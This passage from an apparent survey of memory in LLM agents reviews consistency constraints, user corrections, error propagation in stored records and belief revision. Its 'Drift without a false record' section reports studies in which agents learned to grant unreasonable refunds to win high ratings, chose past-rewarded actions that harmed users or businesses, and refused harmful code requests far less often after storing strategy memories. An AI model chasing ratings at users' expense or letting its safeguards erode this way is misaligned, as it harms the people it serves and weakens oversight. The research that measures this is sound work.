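| Feedback of the most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Constraint solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Accuracy and consistency did not rise together. Random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points and left consistency unchanged. With the solver alone, consistency was 98.2% and F1 was 72.3% after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, F1 had risen by more than 13 points and consistency had fallen slightly.

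The gain in accuracy may not carry over to other systems. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Exclusion rules are well suited to removing such false beliefs. Kassner and colleagues also labelled only some of the test facts by hand and used the same rules to infer the rest, so beliefs that obeyed the rules were more likely to match the test labels.

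The solver could also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked these features to cats, and together they outweighed both the model's answer and a strong rule against a rat being a cat.

In a brief test, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs after the first batch, about six on average. This raised the final F1 score and consistency by two points each, not counting the direct effect of the corrected beliefs.

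### Corrections from users

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a later system from the same institute that stores statements from users instead of the model's own answers. TeachMe shows the reasoning behind each answer so that a user can find the false step. In one example, it answered that a magnet can attract a penny, and the user added that pennies are made of copper and that magnets don't attract copper. TeachMe can then retrieve these statements for a later question about a copper pan.

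In the main test, a simulated user supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, which happened on about 25% to 30% of the 4,957 questions, or roughly 1,200 to 1,500 times. Accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. Supplying a fact for every training question would have added only about one more percentage point. On a second set of questions, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.9%.

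Eight real users got a larger gain from far less work. Each spent an average of 19 minutes making about 13.5 corrections or other teaching steps on five questions, and accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. But all 31 questions depended on the same five facts, so the result shows only how well corrections carry over to other questions on the same topic. The new facts fixed 41 wrong answers but also made seven right answers wrong.

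TeachMe never held more than about 2,000 facts and had no way to detect contradictions among them. Its most common problem was failing to find facts it had stored, which accounted for 27 of 50 failures that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined. Later systems often find the evidence but don't use it. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory configurations and found that, when a system failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing. Correcting an agent's memory therefore may not change its behaviour.

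### How errors spread through stored experience

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when agents reuse their own records. It tested three agents: one wrote code to answer questions about medical records (2,392 tasks), one planned paths for a car (2,000 tasks), and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices (1,200 tasks). Each started with 100 or 180 records. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was right.

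They compared four rules for adding to memory. The strict filter, a stand-in for a careful human reviewer, stored a run only if its result matched the known correct answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
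| Runs a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run gave worse results than storing no new ones. The language-model judge helped a great deal on medical records, even though more than half of the runs stored there must have been wrong: the agent stored about 1,780 runs but completed only about 750 tasks correctly. On driving, using the same kind of judge gave worse results than adding nothing to memory.

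Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but with correct outputs, to separate the effect of wrong records from other problems. The gap between the two versions grew over time when the agent stored every run or relied on the language-model judge. With the strict filter, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

The effect of deletion also depended on the judge. One method removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When it checked results against the correct answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When it used the language-model judge, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. None of these filters was a logical constraint, and the only one that clearly helped all three agents needed the correct answers.

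### Storing records without storing the rules

General rules seem riskier to keep than records of what happened. Wang and colleagues gave agents ten rounds of 50 training tasks per benchmark and tested them on separate tasks after each round. The tasks involved a simulated household, online shopping and elementary science. Across three models, the average success rate at the end was 53.5% for agents that stored only records and 49.0% for agents that stored only derived rules.

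In their own design, the agent can derive guidance from its records for one task but discards it afterwards. This reached 59.9%. They also tested what happened when the same agent kept its guidance for later use:

| Model and task | Guidance discarded (%) | Guidance stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
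| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Pruning was a weak substitute. One system removed the worst-performing fifth of its frequently used rules every two rounds but outperformed an unpruned rule memory in only one of the six main comparisons. The two systems also retrieved and wrote rules differently, so pruning may not explain the results.

Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction by tracing each rule to the earlier rules that were in the prompt when the agent produced the rule's source records. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. This fits their theory but doesn't prove it, because both generations of rules might have been used on harder tasks.

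### Drift without a false record

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate records. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its behavior was steady until round 60, then deteriorated abruptly. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

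No constraint on the facts would have caught this. The customer did ask for a refund, the agent did grant it and the rating was high, so the records were true and consistent with each other. Someone could have written a separate rule about when the agent may give refunds, but only by foreseeing the problem.

A larger test used 40 invented histories from sales, service, medicine and finance. In an average of 71.8% of cases, seven models from 2025 chose actions that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, none of the models chose such actions. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4%.

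Memories of ordinary work can also weaken safeguards. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of software tasks. Adding these strategies to its prompt reduced its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. The instruction to treat memories as references raised the rate only to 66.9%.

### Checking entries before they are stored

Several systems from 2026 check entries for contradictions or errors as they write them. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses a model's agreement with itself to decide whether to store a fact. Across four models, this reduced the false information stored from real conversations by 20% to 62%, and more capable models did better. A fact that a model gets wrong every time will still pass, for the same reason that majority votes fail as training labels.

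*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes checking each memory entry against the conversation it came from. This can catch something the agent invented while summarising, but not a mistake in the conversation itself.

Other checks are closer to NELL's constraints. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) uses a logic program to test the categories and relations that an agent defines for itself. The program would reject definitions that make every restaurant a city, or that require a trip to have at least one day but also allow it to have none. Because the program tests definitions, finding a particular restaurant filed as a city takes a further check on the facts.

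*Less but Sufficient* (2026) avoids handwritten rules by counting which relations usually occur together in a knowledge graph. Its check can detect relations that can't both hold, broken chains of relations, and second values where only one is allowed, but not type errors. Because the counts come from the graph's own facts, a widespread error could distort the check, as it could with NELL's learned rules.

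### Deciding which entry to keep

A program that finds a contradiction must still determine which side is wrong. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares new information with related entries when saving it, and updates or deletes the entries that conflict. This works when an old entry is out of date, such as the address of a user who has moved house, but if the new information is mistaken, the system may delete a true entry.

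*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests a more careful method, which keeps a probability for each belief and updates it as evidence arrives. In an ablation on three long conversations, replacing the method with a rule that always accepts the latest statement made no difference. The conversations rarely contained unreliable statements that contradicted earlier ones. On a test built around contradictions and outdated facts, the method did much better than the rule, but only when it also had an estimate of each statement's reliability, based on wording such as expressions of doubt.

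How much an agent should revise a memory depends on how reliable the new evidence is. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a user lives in Leeds, and the only alternative is York, so the odds for Leeds are 9 to 1. If a new remark points to York and such remarks are right 60% of the time, the odds become 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6 to 1, and the agent should still be 86% sure of Leeds. If such remarks are right 95% of the time, the odds become 9 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.47 to 1, or 32%. A system that always accepts the latest statement would switch to York in both cases.

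*Belief Memory* (2026) also keeps competing conclusions with their probabilities, so an early mistake doesn't exclude the correct alternative, as it did when NELL accepted "Los Angeles county" as a city.

Many contradictions are hard to find because no statement directly denies another. If a memory records that someone cycles to work and the person later mentions a broken leg, a program needs common sense to infer that the first entry may be out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models recognise such changes, reject questions that assume the old situation, and act on the new one. The best model scored 55.2% overall.

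### Recording what a belief depends on

Truth maintenance, a technique from earlier AI research, stores the reasons for each conclusion so that a program can withdraw the conclusion when a reason fails. *PACMI* (2026) applies it to agent memories written in ordinary language. A language model judges how new evidence affects old entries, and fixed rules limit its decisions. The model can still be wrong, but when it is right, the correction can reach entries that never mention the new evidence.

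*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) examines verdicts that were correct when the agent stored them but later lost their basis. For example, an agent may note that a document passed a check, and someone may then change the standard. The note still accurately records the old check, but the document may not meet the new standard. Storing the reasons for each verdict was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls in the main test. This method works only to the extent that the agent records the reasons correctly.

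A joint statement from a summit on data infrastructure, *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), recommends storing the source and time of every entry and looking up the evidence again when confidence is low.

### The longest records

Measuring drift requires knowing what the memory should contain. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how far a memory has moved from a reference record of the truth, but a working agent rarely has such a record. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) created one by inventing the lives of six users and then having a model write their chats and emails.

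The ranking of memory systems changed between three and nine simulated weeks. A compact summary did best at three weeks, but its accuracy on questions about early events then fell from 96% to 72% as it dropped old material. The accuracy of a graph that kept the source of each claim rose to 90% on the same kind of question. A short test could therefore have favoured a system that was about to get worse. Spencer also found that questions based on badly written entries failed 24% of the time, compared with 2% for clean ones.

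*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes the longest deployment with a detailed record, a coding agent that worked on one research project for eight months, from January to August 2026. Helwig monitored the memory software continuously for the last two months. The small programs that read and write the memory ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with one failure after the first three weeks. The software therefore ran reliably, but these figures don't measure whether the stored entries were true.

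The agent proposed 154 past decisions and 186 failed approaches for long-term storage. After a review, usually done by the agent and checked by a person, 59 of the decisions and 47 of the failed approaches remained, or 31% of the total. Some of the rejected entries may have been trivial rather than false.

The project also gave working code priority over the agent's notes, so the agent had to check an old claim against the code before relying on it.

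Helwig also describes a month-long study of another project with 391 sessions, which concluded that adding formal identifiers and defensive rules to the prompt made the agent's work worse. Neither project ran a comparable version without its memory system. Helwig has published a plan to hide stored notes from the agent for 14 days and count how often it starts to rebuild something that already exists.
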